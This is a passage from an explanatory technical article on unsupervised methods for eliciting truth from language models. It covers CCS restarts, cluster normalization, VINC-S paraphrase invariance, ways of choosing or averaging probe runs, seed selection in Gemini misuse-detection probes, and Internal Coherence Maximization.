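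The method also relies on the pair averages containing little information about the right answer. With film reviews, both texts in a pair contain the same review, so the clusters could separate positive reviews from negative ones. Truth would then add 1 throughout one cluster and subtract 1 throughout the other, and step 3 would erase it just as it erases the planted word. The paper lists this as a possible limitation and reports that it doesn't seem to happen in practice, though it would be hard to notice without labels.

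Cluster normalization doesn't remove the random start from CCS, so a user still has to choose among restarts. Combining cluster normalization with the top component avoids that choice and was the most accurate label-free option on the random words.

### Requiring the same answer to a paraphrase

VINC-S, a method from Belrose, Mallen and colleagues (2024), uses the fact that a true statement remains true when reworded. As Schouten and Bloem summarize it, the method splits the top component's objective into separate terms, then adds a term for invariance to paraphrase and an optional term that uses labels. It also reduces to an eigenvector calculation, so it needs no restarts.

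In simplified notation, let $s_{jw}$ be the difference between the two texts' scores when question $j$ appears in wording $w$, and let $\bar s_j$ be its average over wordings. An objective in this spirit is

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}\; \sum_{j,w} s_{jw}^2 \;-\; \gamma \sum_{j,w} (s_{jw} - \bar s_j)^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A direction that responds to the phrasing of a question gets different scores for different wordings and pays for it. Ordinary CCS can train on several wordings together, but its loss compares only the two texts within a pair, so a probe that answers "Yes" to one wording and "No" to another can still have a low loss.

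The penalty can remove a rival direction only if the paraphrases change the feature that direction tracks. A direction based on a planted word would be inconsistent across wordings if each wording of a review ended in a freshly drawn "Banana" or "Shed", but the penalty would have no effect on it if every wording kept the same word. The penalty also can't remove directions based on features such as popular belief, which survive any faithful paraphrase. Schouten and Bloem discuss VINC-S but don't include it in their accuracy comparison.

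### Other uses for the ten runs

People can keep CCS and its restarts but drop the lowest-loss rule. Ranking runs by held-out loss would guard against overfitting, but it could still favor a probe that tracks a feature other than truth.

Averaging the runs' predictions would avoid ranking the runs. A run may have its classes reversed, so the signs have to be matched first. One label-free way is to pick any run as a reference and reverse every run whose scores correlate negatively with the reference's across questions. A degenerate run that outputs 0.5 for every statement has almost no effect on the average.

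If the runs split into two equally confident groups, one following truth and the other a rival feature, averaging them gives the larger group's answer. Suppose each run has a 75% chance of finding truth. There is then a 92% chance that at least six of ten runs find it. Keeping the lowest-loss run does slightly better if truth has the lower loss, but nearly always fails if the rival has it. Averaging is therefore safer when it isn't known which feature has the lower loss, as long as most runs find truth. If most runs find the rival, averaging will almost certainly give the wrong answer.

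It's unclear whether anyone has tested sign-aligned averaging on CCS restarts, or compared selection by held-out loss with selection by training loss. The arguments for averaging and for using held-out loss are theoretical for now.

Reporting every run, as Farquhar and colleagues do, doesn't produce a single classifier, but it shows disagreement that selecting one run would hide. A user without labels could count how often the runs give different answers. If the runs often disagree, many of their answers must be wrong, but they can also agree on wrong answers.

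A few labels would help more. If one run is 93% accurate and another 48%, as on ent_bank at the period token, the good run would get about 19 of 20 labelled questions right and the bad one about 10, so the labels would almost always identify the better run. They would also show which side corresponds to "Yes". Separating a 90% run from an 86% run would take far more labels, roughly 500 for the difference to reach two standard errors if the runs' errors were independent. With that many labels, it would make more sense to train a probe on them.

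Labels are more informative on questions where the runs disagree. When two runs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so every label favors one of them. If the better run is right on 80% of these questions, a majority of five labels picks it 94% of the time. Labellers have to be able to answer the questions reliably. If one run tracks truth and the other tracks what most people believe, the two will disagree mainly on common misconceptions, and a labeller who shares the misconceptions would pick the wrong run. This procedure also seems to be untested on CCS.

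### How much selection gains when labels are available

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, gives a sense of how much seed selection can achieve under better conditions. Every probe trains on labelled prompts, and the selection loss is a weighted average of error rates in which a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

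Choosing among 100 seeds by validation loss cut test loss by only 0.008 on average (median 0.003), far less than changing the type of probe did. The median seed had a test loss of 0.064 with a simple linear probe and 0.025 with the best type of probe, a difference 13 times the median gain from selection. The paper recommends working on the type of probe first, but still advises training several seeds.

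For many types of probe, the best of the 100 seeds on the test data did much better than the one selected. The validation prompts deliberately differed from the test prompts. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were about coding in the test set but not in the validation set. Even a loss that used labels was therefore an imperfect guide to which seed would do best on new prompts. CCS training loss uses neither labels nor new prompts, so there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide.

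The comparison is limited because the Gemini paper found that seeds varied most for non-linear probes, whereas CCS restarts can differ widely even though the probe is linear. With that much variation, selecting among restarts can help more, but it can also do just as much harm.

### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Internal Coherence Maximization, the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a language model finds coherent. The score of a set is

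$$U = \alpha \cdot P - I$$

where $P$ adds up the log probability the model gives to each label after seeing all the other labelled examples, $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, for instance, so labelling both "True" is a contradiction.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the language model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. This lets it escape a poor starting point, whereas a CCS run stays near the local minimum where it began. The language model then trains on the resulting labels.

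| Task | CCS | Internal Coherence Maximization |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correctness of maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA, correctness of answers | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca, better of two responses | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The gap between the methods would probably be larger if the CCS figures didn't rely on labels to choose the layer and sign. But some of the gap may come from fine-tuning rather than from better labels, because Internal Coherence Maximization fine-tunes a whole language model while CCS fits one linear probe. A linear probe trained with the correct labels would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one in this comparison.

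The labels "True" and "False" give the method a natural way to fix the sign, because the model has already learned what those words mean. The method is also fairly robust to its random initial labels. When all of them were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter model fell only moderately. It takes far more compute than training ten probes, since the language model has to process many labelled examples at every step.

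Internal Coherence Maximization still depends on salience. In one test, the right answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task made the sun an obvious criterion. With the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews, the method could instead settle on labels that follow the planted word, since a language model could very easily predict those labels from the other examples and they wouldn't contradict each other.
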